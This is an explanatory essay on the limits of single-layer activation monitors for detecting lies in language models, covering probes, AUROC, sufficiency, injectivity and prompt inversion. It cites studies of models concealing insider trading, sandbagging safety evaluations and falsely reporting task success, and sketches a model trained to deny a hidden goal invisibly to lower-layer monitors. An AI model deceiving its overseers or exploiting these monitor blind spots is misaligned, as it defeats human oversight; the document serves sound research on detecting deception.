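# What monitors and interventions reading a single layer can and cannot detect

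## What does a monitor that reads one layer see?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and picking one. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and anyone who runs the model can record the numbers each layer produces, called activations. Safety researchers record activations to look for things that may not be apparent in the text, especially lying, and change them to push the model towards other behaviour. Many of these monitors and steering rules work at only one of several dozen layers. Whether one layer is enough depends first on what a layer contains.

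### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that appears in much of the work on lie detection, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. For one token, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as

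h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of the residual stream, describing it as a channel shared by the parts of the network. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the total unless a later layer adds its negative. The formula allows this, so a monitor that reads a late layer can miss something an early layer wrote.

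The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Attention computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the newest token's query with an earlier token's key sets the weight of that earlier token, and the attention output is the weighted sum of the values. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that the software stores the keys and values of all past tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. A token late in an answer therefore draws on the whole conversation at every layer. A monitor that records only that token's vector misses the cached keys and values that the next token will use.

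The key-value cache holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream, though. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual vectors at the same layer. The layer normalises each vector, multiplies it by a frozen matrix and, for keys, applies a rotation that depends on the token's position. The team removed the cache from six small models, recomputed everything from scratch and got the same output, token for token. So anyone who records every token's vector as it enters a layer can compute that layer's keys and values. Other layers' keys and values are computed from other vectors.

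### Four kinds of access

"Reading the activations" can thus mean very different amounts of data. The counts below are for a conversation of 1,000 tokens in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Access | What the monitor records | Numbers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vector reading | One token at one layer | 8,192 |
| Layer slice | All tokens so far at one layer | about 8.2 million |
| All layers at one token | One token at all 80 layers | about 655,000 |
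| Full grid | All tokens at all layers | about 655 million |

A "one-layer monitor" may use a single vector or a whole slice, and most published ones fall somewhere between. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of all tokens in a response and scores the average. For a linear score, this gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect the result. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores every token and keeps only the highest score, so a spike at a single token is preserved. Both monitors had the whole slice available but used a small summary of it. Other detectors read much of the grid, such as the "axial" probe in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026).

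### Reading with a probe, writing by steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. The usual kind is linear, a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. With h for the activation vector, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Training chooses the vector w and the number b so that p is near 1 on the examples labelled deceptive and near 0 on the honest ones. The product w·h measures how far the activation lies along one direction, and the part of the activation at right angles to w has no effect on the score. Some researchers skip the regression and set w to the difference between the mean activations of two groups, as Al Zami and colleagues do with deceptive and honest role-play. Either way, the monitor needs one dot product per response and no extra run of the model.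 The operator then picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

Steering uses the same space in the other direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the additive form, for layer ℓ and token position i:

h̃(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ, i) + αv.

Here v is a fixed vector, often again a difference of two group means, and α sets the strength. The weights do not change, so the remaining layers process the altered vector as they would any other. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect on the output depends on the vector already there and on the computation that follows. By contrast, the score of a probe at the steered layer and token changes by exactly α(w·v) before σ is applied. A large change in the probe's score can therefore accompany a small change in behaviour, or the reverse.

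### What counts as a lie

A probe needs labelled examples, and "deceptive" is a hard label to assign. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Applying this label requires knowing what the model was trying to do. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be producing a trained response without any expectation about what Alice will believe. A model prompted to play a deceitful character may just be following an instruction inside a fiction. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere.

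One workaround is to drop intent and label falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model makes although it believes them to be false. (If the belief is mistaken, the statement can even be true.) They accept three kinds of evidence about belief:

- The conversation itself contains clear evidence, such as a tool result.
- The model asserts the opposite once the researchers remove whatever pressure or incentive was acting on it.
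- Its training is known to have instilled the belief.

Evidence of the first kind makes the statement a contextual falsehood. For example, an agent might report that a file transfer succeeded when it failed, and a careful reader of the transcript can catch this. The other knowing falsehoods are introspective, meaning that labeling them requires knowing something about the particular model. A denial of a hidden goal is the clearest example, since the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Lies about well-known facts are treated separately, because any competent model can be presumed to hold the belief. Al Zami and colleagues use an example from ordinary question answering, a benchmark in which Llama denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The reply "I do not know the answer." is a lie 78 times and honest 112 times.

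Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the label does not depend on the model and one dataset works for many models. The narrower target excludes misleading truths and omissions, such as when the agent in *AgentDecept* reported the songs it had added to a playlist but not the removals it had abandoned. Belief also remains hard to establish. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. When a second model reviewed the candidates with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Researchers also disagree about role-play. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measure lies against the beliefs of the default assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther counts as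 lying whenever it speaks in character. They chose this standard for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. Smith and colleagues regard such cases as ambiguous.

### The standard example

Most later work uses *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) as a point of comparison. The paper trains linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two training sets. One consists of simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. The other uses instruction pairs, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same factual sentence, for example one about the blue whale, as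 the model's reply in both cases, and train the probe to tell which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe relies on the trace the instruction leaves on the words after it, rather than on whether the completed sentence is true.

In their replication on the same model, von Klinski and colleagues read the instruction-pair probe at layer 22, a little over a quarter of the way up. They chose that layer because the probe did best there on a separate set of deceptive role-play, and they describe this procedure as consistent with the original one. Under their default rule, which takes the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data, they would have used layer 4. Telling the two prompts apart is evidently easy, and success at it is a poor guide to which layer is useful for catching lies.

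Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on more realistic behaviour, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that underperforms on purpose in safety evaluations. They report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that read one direction at one layer. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They judged even this performance insufficient for a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues got weaker results with the same method on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, where the mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689.

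### Why a high AUROC can go with poor detection

Researchers like AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. Hopkins and colleagues chose it for that reason, to separate how well a detector ranks cases from how well someone has calibrated it. An operator, however, has to pick a threshold, and usually a strict one. Suppose that honest responses get scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and deceptive ones from the same distribution shifted up by 2. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, and with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution

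AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92.

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the operator must set the threshold at 2.33. That is above the average deceptive score, so the monitor catches only 1 − Φ(0.33), or about 37%, of deceptive responses. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, out of 100,000 responses the monitor catches 37 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises 999 false alarms. Under the same assumptions, catching 95% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.998.

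The gap can be even wider, because AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to that average, so a detector could catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They replayed the transcripts of tool-using agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe at layer 27 to flag reports that the execution record contradicts. On transcripts from Google's Gemini models, the AUROC was 0.979. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 7 of the 37 false reports (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases. The false-positive rate also applies to each turn, so false alarms add up over a run. If turns were independent, a 1% rate would falsely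 flag an honest run of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length, about 15% of the time. And because the probe reads GLM's processing of the transcript, it can't detect anything Gemini represented internally that the transcript does not reveal.

A false-positive rate also depends on which honest responses are used to measure it. Al Zami and colleagues tested a middle-layer probe on Llama's false denials of knowledge. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The lies mostly scored above the honest answers in the same dataset, but the probe flagged none of the 139 lies because they all scored below the top 1% of ordinary chat. The same mismatch can also raise a probe's reported detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues computed their AUROCs against honest responses in the test settings, but their detection rates against unrelated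 chat. If honest and deceptive scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean only about 56% detection at a 1% false-positive rate among honest responses from the same setting.

### A toy model

Real models mix several difficulties, so it helps to have an artificial case in which everything is known. In this case, a model answers yes-or-no questions. The bit t is the true answer, which the model knows, and the bit a is the answer it gives. The two bits are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model lies when a differs from t, that is, when ta = −1.

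The residual vector has two coordinates, and the model has three layers at which a monitor could read it:

| Layer | Residual vector |
|---|---|
| Early | (t, 0) |
| Middle | (t, a) |
| Late | (0, a) |

Between the early and middle readings, the network adds (0, a), where a is the answer it will output. Between the middle and late readings, it adds (−t, 0), which removes the truth, t, from the stream and leaves only the answer. A linear probe at any of the three layers computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from the coordinates x₁ and x₂ and compares the result with a threshold.

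## When does one layer hold all the information the question needs?

At the toy model's late layer, the residual vector is (0, a). This vector still contains the answer but no longer contains the truth, so it seems that no monitor could use it to detect a lie. We can use statistics to prove this, and to ask whether a layer in a real model has kept the information a monitor needs, which nobody can tell just by looking.

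### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any quantity calculated from data. Ronald Fisher, who introduced the concept of sufficiency in the early 1920s, called a statistic sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the question asked. Formally, a statistic T(X) is sufficient for an unknown θ if the distribution of the data X, given the value of T(X), does not depend on θ. Anyone who knows T(X) then learns nothing more about θ from the rest of X.

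Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. Any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), so the count k is sufficient and the order of the tosses is irrelevant. The factorization theorem turns this into a general test. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

p(x; θ) = h(x) · g(T(x), θ),

where h does not involve θ, and g depends on the data only through T.

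Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question and on assumptions about how the data arise. If each coin toss can influence the next, the order matters and the number of heads is no longer enough. Similarly, a monitor might average a probe's score over all the tokens of a response. That average is sufficient for detecting deception if the scores are independent and normal with a fixed variance and deception shifts them all equally, but not if deception appears as a spike at one token.

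### The lowest possible error

In lie detection, θ has only two values. Let p₀(x) be the probability density of the activation x among honest responses, and p₁(x) its density among deceptive ones. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, Λ(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x). Since

p₀(x) = p₀(x) · 1 and p₁(x) = p₀(x) · Λ(x),

the factorization theorem with h = p₀ shows that Λ is sufficient. (Where p₀ is zero, Λ is infinite, and taking h = p₀ + p₁ gives the same result.) The 8,192 numbers of a single-vector reading, or the 8.2 million of a layer slice, therefore reduce to one number without any loss for this question. The difficulty is that nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for a real model. A probe is an attempt to approximate Λ, or at least to rank responses in the same order.

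The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 implies that no monitor with the same false-positive rate catches more deceptive responses than one that raises an alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold. For the earlier example of normal scores with means 0 and 2, Λ(x) = e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so a threshold on x is optimal. The 37% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore the most that any monitor can get from that score, and a monitor would need to read something else to do better.

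Now suppose that honest and deceptive responses are equally common, and that a monitor raises an alarm whenever x falls in some region A. Its probability of error is

½P₀(A) + ½(1 − P₁(A)) = ½ − ½(P₁(A) − P₀(A)).

The best region contains every x at which p₁ is larger than p₀. The value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) for that region is the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions, so

lowest possible error = (1 − TV)/2.

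TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For the normal scores it is about 0.68, and the lowest possible error is 16%.

When deception is rare, minimising errors is a poor goal. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, the monitor with the fewest errors flags a response only when Λ exceeds 999, and on the same normally distributed scores it catches 0.7% of the deceptive responses. Operators fix a false-positive rate instead. The detection rate still cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV.

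At the toy model's late layer, the vector (0, a) is (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability whether or not the model is lying, so TV is 0 and the lowest possible error is ½. Any monitor of this vector, however complex, flags lies exactly as often as honest answers. The early layer's vector, (t, 0), is equally useless for detecting lies. At the middle layer, honest answers give (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and lies give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two sets don't overlap, so TV is 1, although how much of this information a probe can use depends on its type.

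### Slices can only lose information

By the data-processing inequality, if Y is computed from X with no further access to the label, Y contains no more information about the label than X does. This holds for total variation (TV) because any rule of the form "raise an alarm if f(x) is in B" is also a rule about x, so a monitor of X can copy any monitor of Y = f(X). The inequality also holds for mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The two sides are equal when Y is sufficient for the label.

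In a model with fixed weights, each layer slice is a function of the slice below it. For honest and deceptive responses from an 80-layer model, this gives

TV(text) ≥ TV(slice 1) ≥ TV(slice 2) ≥ … ≥ TV(slice 80).

In the toy model, TV rises from 0 at the early layer to 1 at the middle layer. This doesn't break the rule, because the rule applies to a full slice and the toy model shows only one token's vector, which can gain information from one layer to the next. The bit a, or whatever the model computed it from, must have come from another token through attention, perhaps from an instruction to lie. The full early slice would have contained both bits, in different tokens' vectors.

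The inequality alone is not enough to choose a layer to monitor, because it would always favor the lowest one. The lowest slice is just the text, with one embedding vector per token, and no higher slice contains more information about anything. Yet nobody looks for lies in the embeddings, because the model has not yet put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. When a probe on Llama does best at layer 22, that result shows how easily the probe can read the layer, not how much information the layer contains.

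The inequality also limits what activations can add to a transcript. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on two layers to predict whether Qwen3 reasoning models would answer hard mathematics problems correctly. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe did not beat the best such baseline by 0.05, the margin the team had set before the experiment for crediting a probe with using information from the hidden states.

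The same study includes a label that the text so far may not determine. Some wrong solutions remain recoverable until a particular step, after which new attempts almost always fail. Subhnil and colleagues define this step by the success rates at that point and at all later points in the same solution. Because the model samples its tokens at random, a monitor reading the solution as it is written cannot always predict those later points. No single probe they tested located the step more accurately than a rule based only on solution length. We would expect this result if the information were missing, though a better probe might still succeed. A monitor predicting whether a model will lie in its next paragraph faces the same limit, because a slice fixes the probabilities of the next token but not which token the software draws.

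### What a slice fixes and what one vector leaves out

Attention and the feed-forward part compute each slice from only the slice below it and the fixed weights. Each slice therefore determines every slice above it and the probabilities of the next token.

Qasim and colleagues tested this by running "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" through SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, and replacing the second prompt's residual stream at one layer with that of the first. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gives for the Australian question. This happened at each of the model's 30 layers, and at each of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The same weights were processing the same vectors, so the outputs had to match unless some other channel in the software carried information past the residual stream. The test rules out such a channel.

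A slice is thus enough to determine what the model will output next, but it doesn't necessarily reveal whether that output is honest. In the toy model's late layer, (0, a) fixes the answer completely but contains no information about whether the answer is a lie.

The last token's vector is enough by itself to compute the model's output only after the final attention step, when the remaining operations treat each token separately. Suppose a monitor records that vector at layer 40. In later layers, the last token keeps attending to other tokens, using keys and values computed from vectors the monitor did not record. A password from early in the conversation might reach the last token only at layer 60.

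A monitor with one slice can calculate the next token's probabilities exactly but cannot directly continue the text after that. Each new token starts at the bottom of the stack, and at every layer it reads the past tokens' keys and values for that layer. A slice from layer 40 is enough to compute the keys and values from there upwards. The model computed the lower ones from lower slices, and the network cannot run backwards to restore them. The memory-saving scheme of Qasim and colleagues, which stores residual vectors in place of old keys and values, has the same restriction, because a stored vector helps to rebuild the keys and values only for layers above the point where the software saved it. Rebuilding them for every layer means starting from the embeddings, which amounts to running the model on the text again.

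One can recover the lower slices indirectly by working out the text from the slice and rerunning the model on that text. This works only if no two texts produce the same slice.

### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, a transformer gives any two different prompts different final vectors at their last tokens. Injectivity therefore holds for a single vector, not just for a slice. The theorem covers left-to-right models with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth components. Training must start from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and take a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

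The proof has three steps:

1. The last token's vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. This holds for each component (matrix products, the exponentials in attention, normalisation, smooth activation functions such as GELU), and combining analytic functions gives another analytic function.
2. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is then also analytic in the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it vanishes everywhere. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to exclude the first case. If the last tokens differ, the rest of the network can be silent so that the embeddings alone separate the prompts. If the difference comes earlier, one attention head can copy the first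 mismatched token to the end. Randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in a set of volume zero, and there are only finitely many pairs of prompts.
3. A training step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Outside a set of volume zero, this map is locally invertible. It can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it onto the set where prompts collide, so the chance of a collision is still zero after training.

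*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that at each layer, including intermediate ones, either every choice of weights gives some pair of prompts the same vector, or almost no choice does. The paper lists ReLU activations (which have a kink at zero), clipping of weights or gradients, and training in low precision as outside the proof. Developers of large models commonly use clipping and low precision, so for their models the theorem is a strong reason to expect distinct vectors but does not guarantee them.

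Experiments support the expectation. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. No model they tested produced a collision, defined as two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 at the last layer. They then appended every possible token to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. The growing distances do not mean that later layers separate prompts better, since the vectors also get longer. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length, separation stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.

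### How the toy model can erase the truth

The theorem allows exceptions, and the toy model is one of them. Its late layer has only two possible vectors for the four combinations of t and a. Nikolaou and colleagues give other exceptions, such as a model in which someone has assigned two words the same embedding. To erase the truth, the toy network has to add exactly −t. A network with randomly initialised weights would miss by some small amount ε and leave (εt, a). A monitor with perfect precision could then read t from the sign of the first coordinate, and TV would be 1.

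Real readings are not perfectly precise. Suppose that the first coordinate carries normal noise with standard deviation σ, while a remains easy to read. Honest answers then have a first coordinate centred on εa and lies have one centred on −εa, so

lowest possible error = 1 − Φ(ε/σ).

The theorem guarantees only that ε is not zero, but a monitor's error depends on how large ε is compared with the noise σ. If ε is three times σ, the error is about 0.1%. If ε is a hundredth of σ, the error is 49.6%, almost as bad as after total erasure.

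Rounding has a similar effect. Let m be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts in a set. von Strauss shows that the vectors stay distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. If they move further, the two closest could meet. Rounding each coordinate to a grid with spacing δ moves it by at most δ/2, so a vector with d coordinates moves by at most √d · δ/2. Rounding therefore cannot cause a collision if δ is below m/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where d is 4,096, that limit is m/64. When von Strauss rounded that model's activations to 8 bits, no prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, and a model with rounded weights can still produce finely graded activations.

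None of these tests shows how well a vector preserves one small difference deep in a long conversation, the kind that often separates a lie from an honest answer. Most of the sampled prompts were unrelated texts, and the search around the closest prompts varied only the final token. Von Strauss measured how far vectors move per changed token and found less movement in longer prompts. But two random prompts differ in nearly every position, so the movement per changed token would shrink with length even if the vectors stayed equally far apart.

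### Recovering the text in practice

Injectivity means that the text is recoverable in principle, and Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers it from a full slice. Because the model processes text from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. SIPIT therefore starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V words and word fragments takes at most T × V trials. SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first, and it tolerates noise of up to half the smallest distance between the candidates' vectors at each position.

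SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

All of this requires the whole slice, because the last token's vector alone doesn't let you check the prompt one token at a time. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so SIPIT needs at most about a million trials to recover 20 tokens, while a blind search over complete 20-token prompts would have about 10⁹⁴ possibilities to try. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single vector as an open problem.

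*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) shows that a trained decoder recovers far more of a prompt from a full slice than from one vector. Given one vector from GPT-2 Small, a network with 57 million parameters got 7.8% of the tokens right and never recovered a whole prompt. A similar network given the full slice at layer 6 recovered 94% of 32-token prompts exactly. With moderate random noise on every coordinate, it still recovered 22.6% of the prompts exactly and got 95.3% of the tokens right.

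Recognising a prompt from one vector is much easier than reconstructing it. Bell added normally distributed noise to single vectors in 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise setting, and had attackers pick the original prompt from a bank of 50,000. In every combination where the model kept its top prediction at least half the time, the best attacker picked the right prompt more than half the time. A single vector therefore identifies its prompt robustly, which is most useful to a monitor that already knows which alternatives to compare.

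Even with a full slice, recovering the input depends on the search method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover ten-token web excerpts from the last-layer slice of GPT-2 Small. For each position, their method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output vector matches the recorded one, then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With twice as many adjustment steps and 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 and 30.6 seconds for the two versions of their method.

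The search failed mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings are close to those of many other tokens. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski could also tell when a recovery had failed without seeing the original text, because after a wrong token the reconstructed vectors no longer matched the recorded ones. The mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in correct recoveries. So the slice held enough information to identify the right text even where the search missed it. The study covers only one small model and very short prompts.

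### Labels that the text does not settle

For a contextual falsehood, the conversation determines the label. If every conversation has its own vector, honest and deceptive responses never share one, so TV is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0 at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails, which is right for contextual falsehoods and precise readings. Since nearly every layer has the information, choosing between layers depends on noise and on what the probe can compute.

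Introspective falsehoods are different because the label depends on the model's weights as well as the text. The theorem compares different prompts in the same model, but judging the sentence "I have no hidden goal" would require comparing the same text in different models. Suppose a developer copies an honest 80-layer model and trains only the layers above the 40th, giving the copy a hidden goal that it denies. When both models process the same conversation, their slices up to layer 40 are identical, so no monitor of those layers can distinguish the lie from the honest denial.

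Above layer 40, the two models' vectors will almost certainly differ, but they would also differ if the developer had trained the copy to write better poetry, so a difference alone is not a sign of deception. A vector also cannot identify the weights the way it identifies the prompt, because 8,192 numbers cannot encode every possible setting of 70 billion weights. The copy's weights are constant, so its vectors may well separate its lies from its honest statements. But a probe can learn which vectors correspond to lies only from examples labelled using knowledge of that model's beliefs, or from other models that happen to represent the difference in the same way.

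## If the information is there, why can a probe fail to read it?

The lowest possible error is defined for a monitor that can compute any function. A real probe computes one kind of function, usually a weighted sum, and learns its weights from a limited number of labelled examples. It can fail even at a layer where honest and deceptive vectors never overlap, either because no weighted sum separates them or because training did not find one that does.

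### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapted information theory to observers with limited abilities. They start from a set V of allowed prediction rules, such as all linear probes. Each rule f takes an activation x and gives a probability to every possible label y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the activation is the average log loss of the best rule in V:

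H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(y | x)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that get no activation and must give every case the same probabilities. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could work out the plain text, so the encrypted message and the plain text hold the same total information about the sender's plans. But the encrypted message holds almost no usable information for a reader who knows only English, and decrypting it creates usable information for that reader.

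A transformer's layers can make information usable to a probe by performing computations that the probe cannot perform itself. Usable information can therefore rise with depth, even though the data-processing inequality prevents total information from rising.

### What a probe's success shows

Researchers who used probes to study grammar disagreed about this question before anyone trained probes to detect lies. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed that researchers should also test each probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label. A probe that does well on the control task may be succeeding on the real task because it can memorise, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

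Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the aim is to measure how much information a representation R holds about a property T, then any probe q gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average log loss. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. But they also showed that this aim makes little sense. If every sentence gets its own vectors, as the injectivity theorem later established for a different class of models, the vectors of a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the model.

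Pimentel and colleagues showed experimentally that even large probes can miss some of the information in a vector. They compared vectors from BERT, an early language model from Google, with fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, since they also identify the word. Yet the probes' estimates of that information were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to learning from finite data and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Usable information is one candidate for that definition.

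Whether a simple or complex probe is better depends on its purpose. A simple probe is better for testing whether the model itself has computed that it is lying, because a complex probe may be doing that computation. If the probe is only meant to raise an alarm, it doesn't matter which of them does the computation. But a sufficiently complex probe on the embeddings is a second language model reading the transcript.

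Even if every attempted probe fails to detect contextual falsehoods, that is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the vector almost certainly holds it. The failure shows only that the tested probes could not use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025), by contrast, treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though defeasible, evidence of absence.

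### When a linear probe cannot beat a constant guess

When the average activation vector is the same in every class, and only then, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess for any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues proved this in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's activations. Convex losses include the logistic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

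For one direction, suppose that honest and deceptive vectors have the same mean μ. The probe's average score is then w·μ + b for both classes. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score. So the probe does no better than one that ignores the activation and always outputs w·μ + b.

For the other direction, take a constant guess equal to the proportion q of deceptive examples, and ask how the logistic loss changes as w moves away from zero. The gradient is

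q(1 − q)(μ_honest − μ_deceptive).

If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step towards μ_deceptive − μ_honest lowers the loss. Some researchers use this difference of means directly as a probe or a steering vector.

The theorem covers many published deception probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, fit a separate linear probe with logistic loss at each of six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. In practice the two means never match exactly, and the probe's performance depends on how far apart they are relative to the spread of the vectors around them.

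### The toy model's middle layer

At the toy model's middle layer, (t, a), the honest vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do the lying vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The theorem therefore applies exactly. The best logistic probe sets w to zero and gives every response a 50% chance of being a lie. Its loss is one bit, the same as for a probe that sees no activation, so the layer holds no linearly usable information about lying.

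The total information is still one bit. The product ta is 1 for every honest answer and −1 for every lie, so a probe that can multiply the two coordinates makes no mistakes. Multiplication is not even necessary. The sum

max(0, t + a) + max(0, −t − a)

is 2 for honest answers and 0 for lies, and a neural network with two hidden units can compute it. If those units belong to the probe, a small nonlinear probe succeeds at the middle layer. If they belong to the model's next feed-forward step, and the model writes the result to the residual stream, a linear probe succeeds one layer later.

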